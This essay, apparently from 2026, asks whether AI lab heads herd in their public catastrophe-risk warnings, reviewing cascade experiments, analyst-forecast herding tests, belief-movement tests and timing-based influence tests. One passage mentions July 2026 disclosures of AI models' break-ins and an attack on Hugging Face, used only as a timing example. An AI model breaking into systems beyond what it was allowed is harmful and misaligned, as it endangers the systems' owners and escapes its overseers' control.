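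The fourth lab head knows that the third would have warned whatever his test showed, so she learns nothing from his warning. She is in the same position he was, so she also warns whatever her test shows, as does everyone after her. For an outsider who understands the process, the first two warnings raise the odds to 5 to 2, or about 71%, and the odds stay there even after a hundred warnings in a row. If ten lab heads had each reported an alarming test directly, the odds would have risen to 1,024 to 1.

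The order of the tests can decide the result. If the first two are alarming and the next two reassuring, all four lab heads warn, but if the reassuring ones come first, none of them does. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculated that even when signals are barely better than a coin toss, a cascade starts within the first four people more than 93% of the time. When signals are right 55% of the time, the eventual cascade is wrong about 43% of the time, so people gain almost nothing from seeing earlier choices, since a person deciding alone would be wrong 45% of the time.

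This kind of cascade depends on the choice being coarse. If the lab heads stated probabilities, the first would say 67% and the second, with another alarming test, 80%. The third, with a reassuring test, would go back down to 67%, and everyone could infer his result. Cascades are therefore more plausible for yes-or-no acts, such as signing the 2023 statement or endorsing slower development in September 2026, than for P(doom) figures. Rounding reduces this difference somewhat, since a lab head who will only say "10%" or "20%" can have evidence too weak to change his answer.

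Stock markets have a partial safeguard against herding that public warnings lack. When investors buy a share, its price rises, which makes it less attractive to the next investor and gives her a reason to act on her own doubts. In the basic model, this is enough to prevent a cascade. Joining a public warning doesn't get harder as others join, and probably gets easier.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who want to be thought good at their jobs. In the model, the second manager repeats the first one's decision, and later managers do the same, even when their own evidence points the other way. Managers lose less standing for a shared mistake than for one they make alone, because a shared mistake looks like bad luck. *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) replied that with independent two-valued signals and suitable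 payoffs, these managers make exactly the same decisions as people in an information cascade. The order and content of the decisions would then not show whether the managers were learning from each other or protecting their reputations.

### Experiments with known signals

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the cascade model with two urns. The experimenters secretly chose one urn and showed each participant a private draw from it. The participants then took turns publicly predicting which urn it was, and the experimenters paid those who were right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early predictions favored one urn.

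In this design the experimenter knows every private signal. If a participant hears two people announce one urn and then announces it too, even though his own draw favours the other, the earlier announcements are the obvious explanation, because he has had no other news. The draws are independent once the urn is chosen, so they share no hidden common shock, and participants can't sort themselves into like-minded groups. The experimenter also knows each participant's reference group, because she decided whose predictions he would hear.

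Participants' predictions alone do not reveal copying, because a participant whose own signal agrees with his predecessors makes the same prediction whether he is copying or not. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Çelen and Kariv, 2004) used signals that could take many values. Before seeing his own signal, each participant named the cut-off at which he would switch from one option to the other. If the cut-off was so extreme that no signal could change his choice, he was in a cascade. If it was less extreme but still favoured the majority's choice, he was leaning towards the majority, but strong contrary evidence would have changed his mind. The study found that participants gave too little weight to the information in earlier choices.

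This turned out to be a common result. Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) pooled 13 cascade experiments. The data set contained 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people, according to a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others*. With that many decisions, Weizsäcker could estimate how often contradicting one's own signal was the better choice in a given situation. When following others was the better choice, most participants failed to do so. On average, they abandoned their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. People who judged the evidence correctly and wanted to earn the most money would have done so as soon as the odds passed 1 to 1.

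Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, that his method exaggerated people's reluctance to follow others. The experimenters had told participants how reliable the signals were, but Weizsäcker estimated the reliability from the draws that happened to occur. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied his method to simulated players who judged the odds correctly but sometimes made mistakes. These players also appeared to hold out too long, switching only when the estimated chance that their own signal was wrong reached 56% or 66%, depending on how error-prone they were.

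They then repeated the analysis with the true reliabilities, on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. About 95% of the data were the same.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How often people followed others when that was the better choice | 44% | 60% |
| Chance of one's own signal being wrong at which people switched | 68% | 61% |

When participants should have relied on their own signal, they did so 92% of the time. Their mistakes also reduced their earnings by less than the number of mistakes suggests. They earned 87% of what the best choices would have paid when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have relied on their own signal. The corrected results still show people leaning slightly towards their own evidence.

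This average includes some heavy copying. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, had seven people guess in public, each with a signal that was right two times out of three. Others saw these guesses and then guessed in private, with signals that were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time. The people with the best signals should never have followed the crowd, because their own signal gave odds of 6 to 1, while a run of identical public guesses contained at most about two real signals, which together gave odds of 4 to 1. Yet when the public guesses against their signal outnumbered those for it by four or more, the average person with an 86% signal followed the crowd. These participants would have earned more if they had never seen the guesses.

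The people with the weakest signals, by contrast, copied too little. They followed a single contrary guess only slightly more often than their own signal, although the incentive to follow it was 1.75 times as strong. March and Ziegelmeyer ran three further experiments to find out why, including one in which participants saw the signals directly and another in which computers made the public guesses. They traced the excessive copying partly to wrong inferences from each guess and partly to errors in combining the evidence. Reputation can't have mattered much, because nobody else saw the copiers' guesses.

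This result gives a reason not to assume that the best-informed lab head is the least likely to copy. A chief executive whose unreleased model gives him unusually good evidence could still set that evidence aside if four rivals disagreed with him, particularly if he forgot that three of them had been influenced by the fourth.

### Stating a number after hearing others

In most cascade experiments, participants choose between two options. In *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2018) asked for a probability instead, which is closer to asking for P(doom). A good was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and participants took turns stating, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be worth 100. They were paid according to the accuracy of their probabilities. From the second participant on, each gave one figure after seeing the earlier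 statements and another after receiving a private signal. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of other people's statements separately from that of the participant's own evidence.

Participants gave their own signal about the right weight, but gave too little to the signals behind their predecessors' statements, whether those statements came early or late. In another version, one person received all the signals directly and weighted them about correctly. Participants could evidently do the reasoning, so Angrisani and colleagues favour the explanation that participants doubted whether their predecessors had interpreted their own signals properly.

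People find it harder to avoid counting the same evidence twice when several others speak at once. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2015) gave each participant a number and asked for the total of all the numbers so far. When people answered one at a time, 75% correctly added their own number to the last total. When groups answered at the same time, many people neglected the overlap between others' totals and imitated too much.

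In a made-up example, the first person has a 3 and announces it. The next two people have a 1 and a 2. Each adds the 3, and they announce 4 and 5 at the same moment. A fourth person who adds those totals gets 9, but the three original numbers add up to only 6, because both totals include the first person's 3. Subtracting 3 once corrects the total. Anyone who averages Geoffrey Hinton's lowered estimate with those of the acquaintances who influenced it makes the same mistake.

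*Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, by Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, describes an investment experiment in which participants saw how many of their predecessors had invested but not how many had declined. Observers similarly can't see which executives considered issuing a warning and decided against it. According to Angrisani and colleagues, participants did much better when they could see at least part of the sequence of decisions instead of a total. A list of executives who have issued warnings is closer to a total than to a sequence.

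### When people see each other's estimates

Experiments can also detect copying without handing out signals, by showing others' estimates to some people but not the rest. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) did this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, with 144 students in Zurich, in 12 sessions of 12. Each student gave five successive estimates for each of six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. For two questions the students saw no one else's answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everybody's estimates. The researchers varied which questions came with which information, so that each question appeared in all three conditions. They paid students for accuracy and did not reward agreement.

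Students who saw other people's answers converged, while those who did not see them hardly changed. The students received no new facts about murders or borders between rounds, so the convergence must have come from seeing the other answers. But the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. The truth often ended up near the edge of the group's range of answers, or outside it. Students who had seen the others' answers also became more confident than those who had not.

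Lorenz and colleagues use the fact that, for any set of estimates, the individuals' average squared error equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance among the estimates. In the precision example with p and h both equal to 1, the individuals' average squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 without copying. When each person puts 80% weight on the group's average, it falls to 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. A lab head's typical error falls from about seven years to about five, though the group's average is no more accurate than before. Copying can therefore benefit the person who copies, while an outsider who treats the new agreement as confirmation is worse off than if he had seen the original disagreement.

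Lorenz and colleagues found that first-round estimates, made before anyone had seen another answer, varied less in the two conditions where others would learn of them. The researchers suggested that students might have guessed more cautiously because they expected to feel uneasy about being far from the rest. The difference arose mainly on the crime questions, and the experiment was not designed to explain it. If the suggestion is right, people can conform to what they expect their peers to say, and a researcher who looked only for movement after a peer had spoken would miss that conformity.

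In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) doubted that influence was as useless as this suggested. They asked American undergraduates 16 factual questions in three conditions of 92 to 96 people each. In one, participants answered twice on their own. In the other two, they saw the first answers of a group of 8 to 10 and discussed each question by text for 90 seconds before answering again. The two discussion conditions differed only in whether the researchers paid for individual or group accuracy.

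People who answered alone didn't improve on any question. Those who discussed the questions improved on 12 of the 16 in both conditions, and their answers moved closer together on more than 80% of the questions. Unlike the Zurich students, they could give reasons as well as numbers. Someone who knows the height of a famous skyscraper can tell the others, who then agree because they have learned something. The groups in Zurich and Pennsylvania both converged, but only the Pennsylvania groups became clearly more accurate. A person who saw only the final answers would not have known which groups to trust.

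Later work found that the structure of the group matters too. Becker, Brackbill and colleagues (2017) reported that influence reliably improves a group's accuracy when no member is much more influential than the others. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. They found that concentrated influence tended to help when a few people's first estimates were wildly too high, because those estimates badly distorted the simple average, but tended to do harm when first estimates were spread more evenly.

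If the AI industry followed one prominent lab head, influence within it would be very concentrated. On this account, whether that made the industry's collective view of the risk better or worse would depend on what the others would have said without him. Nobody has a record of that, and the experiments covered only questions whose correct answers the researchers could look up.

### From students to chief executives

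The features that make copying visible in the laboratory are mostly absent from executives' work. Participants in experiments are usually anonymous and earn money only for being right. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately left out competition, group pressure and the authority of experts. An AI executive's public estimate can affect the company's funding, recruitment and regulation long before anyone knows whether it was accurate. The cascade experiments therefore don't justify inferring that executives probably copy too little, because they mostly measure learning with the reputational motive removed.

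It is also unclear whether concern for reputation would encourage or discourage copying. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, managers protect their reputations by conforming, but Overcoming Bias points out that copying also signals a lack of confidence in one's own judgement. A founder who has raised billions on his vision might rather be conspicuously wrong than be seen following a competitor.

Laboratory participants also type in their own answers, so an experimenter can compare a participant's signal with an answer that no one else has edited. Lawyers and a press office may edit a chief executive's words before they are published, and the lawyers at rival companies face much the same rules on liability and on what a company may tell investors. If these lawyers all remove the same alarming sentence, the published statements will resemble one another even if no executive has copied another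 and no two hold the same belief.

Repeated contact is even harder to reproduce. In a typical cascade experiment, the researcher sets the order, each person decides once per round, and the analysis treats each round as independent. The heads of AI labs choose when to speak, and they have known each other for years. One might soften a warning in May to return a favour from April, or exaggerate it because he expects a rival to respond in June. They can also talk privately, so the public statement that seems to start a sequence may be the end of an earlier conversation.

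The participants in an urn experiment know that the signals are independent and that each is right, say, two times out of three. A lab head has to guess how good his rivals' evidence is and whether their tests share the faults of his own. This uncertainty can produce herding. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model by Avery and Zemsky in which poorly informed traders follow an early group because they wrongly believe it knows something, even though prices adjust. A lab head could make the same mistake about a competitor who has gone quiet about his newest model and started to sound worried.

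The estimates from the cascade experiments are averages over thousands of people, and individuals vary widely. March and Ziegelmeyer's participants split almost equally into people who learned well from others, people who conformed too much, and people who clung to their own signals. If five lab heads were a random draw from that population, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one conformed too much, but the experiment could not show which one.

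## Tests on forecasters whose predictions can be scored

Stock analysts and economic forecasters resemble AI executives more than laboratory students do, because they publish estimates under their own names, their careers depend on how those estimates look, and outsiders can't see their private evidence. But companies eventually report their earnings and statistical offices publish the inflation rate, so researchers can check whether forecasters' errors show the pattern herding would produce.

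### The S statistic

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test for herding among analysts who forecast company earnings. It requires each analyst's forecast, the consensus of other analysts' forecasts just before it, and the earnings the company later reported.

If an analyst reports her best estimate, the outcome should be equally likely to fall above or below it. This should hold whether her estimate is above or below the consensus, because she knew the consensus when she made the estimate. If her above-consensus estimates usually turned out too high, she could improve them by lowering them.

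Suppose the consensus is 10, but an analyst's own evidence leads her to a best estimate of 14, and her errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. If she reports 14, her forecast will be too high half the time. If she herds toward the consensus and reports 12, it will be too high about 31% of the time. If she exaggerates her disagreement and reports 16, which economists call anti-herding, it will be too high about 69% of the time.

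To calculate S, a researcher takes all the forecasts above the consensus and finds the share that turned out too high, then takes all those below the consensus and finds the share that turned out too low. S is the average of the two shares. With F for the forecast, C for the consensus and A for the actual outcome,

S = ½ × [Pr(F > A, given F > C) + Pr(F < A, given F < C)]

Honest forecasts give an S of 0.5, herding a lower value and anti-herding a higher one. Suppose six of ten forecasts are above the consensus and four of those turn out too high, while two of the four below it turn out too low. S is then ½ × (4/6 + 2/4), or 0.58. With only ten forecasts, chance alone could give honest analysts anything from about 0.18 to 0.82, so 0.58 is weak evidence of anti-herding. Distinguishing 0.58 from 0.5 with the usual 95% confidence would take about 140 forecasts, evenly split around the consensus.

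Measures of clustering count any closeness between forecasts as a sign of herding, even when it comes from shared evidence. S doesn't depend on how close the forecasts are. If every analyst reads the same report, their forecasts bunch together, but the outcome is still equally likely to fall on either side of an honest forecast. The earlier precision example had two equally tight groups of lab heads. With the published report as the consensus, S would be 0.5 for the group that never copies and about 0.29 for the group that moves 80% of the way back to the report.

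The shared report may also be badly wrong, or a recession may hit every company after the analysts have published. Nearly all the forecasts then err in the same direction, which raises one of the two shares and lowers the other. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from 1998, when 83% of German analysts' forecasts were too high. That year, 86% of the forecasts above the consensus were too high, but only 18.5% of those below it were too low. The two shares averaged 0.523, close to neutral. Habitual optimism cancels out in the same way.

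Bernhardt and colleagues found that American analysts anti-herd, meaning that they overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. Naujoks and colleagues found the same in 77,279 German forecasts from 1994 to 2005, with an S of 0.583 overall and above 0.5 in every year. Even analysts covering the Neuer Markt, Germany's exchange for young technology companies, anti-herded during the dot-com bubble, although popular opinion blamed them for following one another. Anti-herding was stronger for companies that many analysts covered in the German data but weaker for such companies in the American data, so the two studies don't consistently support the idea that people exaggerate more when they have a bigger crowd to stand out from.

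Analysts can influence each other and still produce an S of 0.5. An analyst may move towards the consensus because the others probably know something, but S stays at 0.5 if she honestly reports her new best estimate. Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other’s Forecasts?*, used a different method to separate influence from shared news. They estimated that when an analyst publishes a forecast one cent above a colleague's latest, the colleague raises hers by 0.21 to 0.36 cents. Analysts can evidently learn a good deal from one another and still exaggerate their remaining differences. S detects a gap between what people believe and what they publish, so it is better suited to reputational herding than to learning from peers.

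### False signs of herding

Even the anti-herding may not be real. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, worked out what the standard tests would show for forecasters who never look at one another's predictions. If the forecasters disagree because each has private evidence and uses it well, the tests correctly find neither herding nor anti-herding. But the tests give false results if the disagreement comes from noise, which Clements defines as anything in a forecast that makes it less accurate.

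Suppose a forecaster pays no attention to other people's forecasts. Her best estimate and the consensus are both 10, but a passing mood leads her to publish 13. The outcome will probably be below 13, so one common test would classify her as anti-herding because her forecast was above the consensus and too high. By the next quarter the mood has passed and she publishes 10. Another common test checks whether forecasters who were above the consensus later revise downwards, and it would classify her as herding.

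Clements used regression versions of both tests. In these, the size of the false effect equals the share of the variance in the forecaster's distance from the consensus that is due to noise. If noise accounts for a third of that variance, both regressions have a slope of −1/3, which indicates herding in one test and anti-herding in the other.

| Why forecasters who never copy disagree | Test on revisions | Test on forecast errors (regression version of S) |
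|---|---|---|
| Each has private evidence and uses it well | No herding | No herding |
| Their forecasts contain noise | False herding | False anti-herding |
| Nobody ever observes the true past values | False herding | False anti-herding |

Many ordinary habits count as noise in this sense. Forecasters may trust their own evidence too much or too little, hold fixed personal views about long-run growth, or use different statistical models. They may also fear errors in one direction more than the other, as does someone who would rather overstate the risk of an AI catastrophe than understate it.

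The last row of the table also resembles the AI case. If forecasters see only imperfect signals of inflation and never the true figure, other people's forecasts contain useful information about it, and the tests give misleading results for forecasters who fail to use it. AI executives likewise have never seen a true past value of the risk. The tests can also fail if the researcher assumes forecasters knew a consensus they hadn't seen. A researcher could easily make this mistake with lab heads, who may exchange their real views in private.

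Clements then applied the tests to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using about 150 people at each forecasting horizon. According to the revision test, around 60% of the inflation forecasters herded. According to the test on forecast errors, around half of them anti-herded, and S was above 0.5 for more than 80% of them. Another test, part of which is immune to noise, rarely found either herding or anti-herding. Noise would produce this combination of results, and Clements concluded that the evidence for either was far from compelling.

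Tests on exchange-rate forecasts conflict in a similar way. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt studied nine currencies up to 2024, most of which had an average of 40 to 50 forecasters. A revision test pointed to herding in 86% of cases when they assumed that forecasters knew the current consensus, but in only 44% when they assumed that forecasters knew the previous one. The tests on forecast errors leaned towards anti-herding. Allayioti and Garratt attributed most of the disagreement among forecasters to differing views and noise.

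The same doubt applies to the stock analysts. An S of 0.58 fits analysts who deliberately exaggerate to be noticed, but it also fits analysts who sincerely trust their own evidence too much. S can also be misleading in the other direction. Naujoks and colleagues warned that analysts who merely start from the last reported earnings and adjust slowly would appear to herd, though the researchers found little sign of this in their own data.

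### Herding among traders

Traders publish no forecasts, so researchers can't calculate S for them. The older approach measures whether fund managers bought or sold the same shares more often than chance would explain. Wermers did this for the mutual fund industry from 1975 to 1994 in *Mutual Fund Herding and the Impact on Stock Prices*. He found little clustering in the average stock, but much more in small stocks and among growth-oriented funds. The stocks that many funds bought outperformed those that many sold by 4% over the next six months. The funds therefore seem to have been acting on good information, but each could have found it alone or copied it from the others.

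Cipriani and Guarino (2012), in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, argued that no measure of clustering can distinguish herding from common information, because a public announcement can also make everyone buy at once. Nobody records the private information that herding traders ignore, so Cipriani and Guarino modeled how that information reaches a market and estimated the model from the sequence of trades.

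In the model, something may happen at the start of a day that changes the value of a company's shares. If it does, some traders receive a private signal about whether the news is good or bad, and the signal may be wrong. Everyone else trades for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sets the price and learns from the trades but doesn't know whether anything has happened.

After a run of purchases, the market maker raises the price cautiously, because the purchases may be a coincidence. An informed trader knows that something has happened, so she takes the same purchases as stronger evidence of good news. She may then value the shares above the current price and buy them, even though her own signal was bad. Public information doesn't have this effect because it moves the market maker's price by as much as her valuation, so she is no more eager to buy than before.

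Cipriani and Guarino fitted the model to trading in Ashland Inc. on the New York Stock Exchange over the 252 trading days of 1995, with about 149 observations a day, including intervals in which nobody traded. They estimated that relevant events occurred on 28% of days, that informed traders made up 42% of the market on those days, and that their signals were wrong 39% of the time. Using these data, they firmly rejected a version of the model in which signals are always right and nobody has a reason to herd.

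Some informed traders would have bought despite a bad signal in 30% of trading periods, and some would have sold despite a good one in 37%. On days with an event, an average of 2% of the traders with bad signals would have bought and 4% of those with good signals would have sold, although the second figure reached 29% on one day. On average, the price differed from what it would have been without herding by 4% of the shares' expected value.

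These figures depend on the model being right, since nobody observed any trader ignoring her own signal. Cipriani and Guarino tested one alternative explanation, that uninformed orders come in runs, and allowing for it didn't reduce the estimated herding. The method can't be applied to AI executives because they make far fewer public statements than there were trades in Ashland stock, and their statements have no price that adjusts to public news.

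### Catastrophe as an outcome

Researchers also lack outcomes against which to score forecasts of catastrophic risk. If one lab head puts the chance of a catastrophe by some date at 2%, another puts it at 10%, and the date passes without one, the odds in favour of the lower figure rise by a factor of only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. A catastrophe that people survived would be more informative, but nobody could collect enough of them for a statistical test.

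Extinction forecasts are even harder to test this way, because S can only be calculated if extinction hasn't happened. So far, every estimate above the consensus has been too high and none below it has been too low. S is therefore ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, however much the speakers have copied each other.

S doesn't suit probabilities, even for events that sometimes happen. Suppose the consensus on a series of events is 15%, and two honest forecasters say 20% and 10%. The first is too high whenever the event fails to happen, which is 80% of the time, while the second is too low only 10% of the time. S is the average of the two, 0.45, so they look like herders. A researcher can avoid this by comparing a forecaster's probabilities with how often the events happen. If the events he rates at 20% happen 30% of the time when he is above the consensus, he has probably been moving his figures towards it.

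### AI executives' forecasts that have fallen due

Lab heads also make forecasts with deadlines. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and that it might write essentially all of it within twelve. After six months, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged that the 90% prediction hadn't come true, but noted that AI's share of code across industries would be extremely hard to measure.

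Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* read the forecast more charitably, as applying only to Amodei's own company. By then he had said roughly this about Anthropic to Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, but Redwood Research concluded that it wasn't true there either. A forum discussion, *Dario Amodei*, scored the forecast as "False in the relevant sense" because the number of lines is a poor measure of who does the work. One participant objected that Amodei had probably meant lines of code.

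All three verdicts went against the forecast, but they concerned different quantities, and a herding test requires everyone to have forecast the same one. It also requires the predictions Amodei's rivals were making just before he spoke. If their figures were lower than his, his forecast was above both the consensus and the outcome. That would count as evidence of anti-herding, but a single such miss is weak evidence because half of all honest forecasts above the consensus turn out too high.

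A larger forecast can be scored soon. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Amodei, his colleague Jack Clark and Anthropic all expected AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by early 2027. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely at the time. A test for copying between companies should count these as one forecast, because all three sources represent the same company.

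Executives can also influence what they predict. Amodei could bring Anthropic closer to 90% by telling his engineers to use AI more, much as a company can adjust its reported earnings to match what analysts expect. Bernhardt and colleagues showed, as Naujoks and colleagues noted, that S can mislead when outcomes respond to forecasts. If lab heads' departures from honesty were as small as the German analysts', five of them would need about 28 scorable forecasts each to reach 140 in total.

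### From capabilities to risk

Suppose a researcher collected enough forecasts about capabilities, jobs and security incidents, and found that lab heads adjust theirs towards one another's. That would make it more likely that they also herd on risk, since they address much the same audience on both. Some risk statements also depend directly on these forecasts. If a lab head fears catastrophe mainly because he expects superhuman AI by 2027, and he took that date from a rival, then part of his risk estimate is copied too.

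But executives have different motives when they warn about risk than when they forecast next year's models, so their risk statements could still be independent. A forecast about next year's models helps sell them, and journalists will check it. A warning about extinction may attract regulation, and nobody will ever be able to show that an estimate of 10% should have been 3%. Scharfstein and Stein's managers herd because they fear being the only ones who are wrong. That fear is weaker when no one can identify the mistake, although a lab head may still fear looking reckless or hysterical today.

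Professional forecasters don't seem to behave the same way on every subject. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, found anti-herding in forecasts for most industrial economies but herding in forecasts for a set of emerging markets. Noise may explain part of the difference, as Clements's work suggests. Still, if results vary this much between forecasts of economic growth in different countries, results from executives' forecasts about coding are a poor guide to their statements about extinction. For the same reason, an executive's bold and exaggerated forecasts about products would not show that the executive speaks independently about risk.

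Nor would herding show whether the public risk figures are too high, because conforming raises some people's figures and lowers other people's.

### Probabilities that move too much

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) describes a test that can be applied without knowing the outcome. It is based on the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind for good reasons should, on average, be growing more certain. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability, and uncertainty is π(1 − π), where π is her current probability. If she updates correctly, her expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

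When a forecaster's probability changes from π to π′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2π − 1)(π − π′). If she updates correctly, her changes from any given π average zero, so the whole expression does too.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) illustrated this in the working-paper version with someone who watches two coin tosses and states the probability of two heads. She starts at 25%, where her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

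Because movement can't be negative, even one person's record can show too much of it. For someone who starts at 10%, there should be a less than 5% chance that total movement exceeds about 1.64. This limit is very forgiving, since a lab head who only switched back and forth between 10% and 25% would have to switch more than 70 times to exceed it.

The test can't show that a single person moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win the election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one raises an observer's probability of a win slightly, so it can climb from 50% to certainty with almost no movement by their measure. A lab head who repeats the industry's usual figure for years could therefore be updating correctly on news that arrives slowly or just reciting the figure.

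Pooling many people's records makes the test more sensitive, but Augenblick and Rabin advise against doing so unless the total movement is at least 3. A fall from 50% to 15% adds only about 0.12, so it would take about 25 changes of that size to reach 3. They had far more data on geopolitical forecasters, with more than three thousand people updating their probabilities for nearly 300 events between 2011 and 2014. These forecasters moved 20% more than they should have, and those who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others.

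Lab heads' risk estimates would move too much if they raised them when rivals sounded alarmed and lowered them when the alarm passed. The estimates would also move too much if lab heads ignored their rivals but overreacted to each of their own test results. Excess movement would be a reason to trust the estimates less, but it wouldn't show whether lab heads had copied their rivals.

The calculation also requires every probability in the series to refer to the same event. A lab head who gives the chance of catastrophe "within ten years" in 2024 and again in 2026 is describing two different periods, so the figure could change even if their view of the risk had not. To produce a usable series, they would have to state the probability of one defined catastrophe by one fixed date, such as the end of 2035, and update it whenever their view changes.

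## What the order and timing of statements can show

Nobody can score most of what AI executives say about catastrophe, but nearly all their public statements have a date, and posts on social media have an exact time. When one lab head issues a warning on Wednesday and a rival issues a similar one on Friday, the rival may have copied the first, or both may have responded to the same news, with the rival hearing it later or taking longer to respond.

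Suppose an AI system causes a serious incident on a Monday, and the heads of two labs hear the news at the same moment. Lab head A writes her own statements and publishes a warning on Wednesday. Lab head B's lawyers need until Friday to approve his. After ten such incidents, B will have followed A by two days every time, and a researcher could predict his warnings from hers almost perfectly, even though hers did not cause his.

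Herding and common information differ in what B would have done if A had spoken at another time. If illness had kept A from publishing until the following week, B would have waited if copying her, but would still have published on Friday if responding to incidents. Timing is therefore most informative when something unrelated to the risk delays or hurries one speaker, though outsiders rarely learn when this has happened.

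Close timing can make coincidence an unlikely explanation. If four lab heads each speak once in a 30-day month, at unrelated moments, the chance that all four statements fall within nine hours is about 1 in 130,000. If a common shock makes them all speak on the same day, at random moments in the same 16 waking hours, the chance is about 41%. A tight cluster is therefore strong evidence that something connected the statements, but that could be an incident all four read about.

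### Testing whether one date depends on another

Companies that expect disappointing profits often warn investors before publishing their results, and companies in the same industry tend to do so at about the same time. Tse and Tucker (2010), in *Within-industry timing of earnings warnings*, suspected that managers like to warn soon after their peers so that investors blame the industry's troubles rather than management. The managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model have a similar motive.

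Tse and Tucker used duration analysis to estimate how likely a company that had not yet warned was to do so at each moment, and whether peers' warnings raised that likelihood. They found that companies brought their warnings forward after peers had warned. They tested other explanations, including that a shock had hit the whole industry and that managers had learned about their own prospects from a peer's warning, and concluded that the clustering was mainly herding.

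An earlier version of the study found no such clustering of good news. This fits a wish to share the blame, because a manager announcing high profits has no blame to share. But *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) showed that bad news can cluster even if no manager imitates another. In its model, a manager can withhold disappointing figures because investors don't know whether he has any. When bad news about the whole market arrives, investors mark down silent companies so far that his company would be valued more highly if he published the figures, so he publishes them at once.

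AI companies' disclosures in July 2026 show the same ambiguity. Anthropic revealed its models' break-ins days after OpenAI revealed the more serious attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic may have found it easier to disclose once OpenAI had done so, which would be reputational herding. Or OpenAI's news may have prompted it to search its own records for similar cases, which would be learning from a peer. The dates fit both explanations, and duration analysis can't help much with so few labs and disclosures.

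Anagnostopoulos, Kumar and Mahdian (2008), in *Influence and Correlation in Social Networks*, devised a test for large online networks. They studied Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and wanted to know whether users picked up tags (the words that label a photo) from their friends. Their model was

ln[p/(1 − p)] = α × ln(a + 1) + β

Here p is the probability that a user who has never used a tag starts using it in a given period, and a is the number of her friends who already use it. A large α means people are much more likely to adopt a tag when their friends already use it. It doesn't show why, because friends may simply photograph the same things.

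To find out, the researchers randomly shuffled the adoption dates among the people who had adopted the tag, then estimated α again. If each user in a chain copies the one before, everyone adopts the tag after the friend she follows. After the shuffle, only about half do, so α changes. If friends merely have similar tastes, their adoption dates follow no particular order, so shuffling them leaves α about the same.

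The data covered 16 months, about 340,000 users who had tagged a photo, and 1,700 tags. Friends tended to use the same tags, since α was above 1 for almost all tags, but shuffling the dates hardly changed α. A second test, based on one-sided friendships, found little sign of influence either. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues concluded that influence was not a likely source of the similarity. They found a faint trace of influence for the misspelled tag "grafitti", though, and a slightly stronger one for the rarer "graffitti". People are less likely to make the same unusual mistake separately than to arrive separately at a correct spelling.

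The shuffle test assumes that, without influence, the dates on which people act are independent. If two friends go to the same concert on Saturday and label their photos with the band's name on Sunday, the test can wrongly indicate influence. A result of "no influence" is therefore more reliable than a result of "influence". Incidents in the AI industry create the same problem, because every lab head sees them and may respond at about the same time.

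The test also fails for four lab heads who all follow one another. Whatever order they speak in, the first has no predecessors, the second has one, the third two and the fourth three. Shuffling the dates changes who speaks when but none of these numbers, so α does not change, and the test detects no influence even if the other three copied the first.

### Measuring the shared cause

Another approach is to measure the common influence directly and check whether peers still matter after allowing for it. The best-known example concerns how doctors took up the antibiotic tetracycline. Coleman, Katz and Menzel traced this in *Medical Innovation*, which became a landmark in research on social contagion. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) argued that this study and several later ones had confused contagion with marketing. If manufacturers advertise heavily in the spring,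 many doctors will start prescribing the drug then, and most of them will have colleagues who started shortly before.

Van den Bulte and Lilien examined what doctors knew about tetracycline and how companies sold it. They saw no reason to expect contagion, but found that the marketing had been aggressive. They then added newly collected advertising data to the original records, and the contagion effects disappeared when they controlled for marketing.

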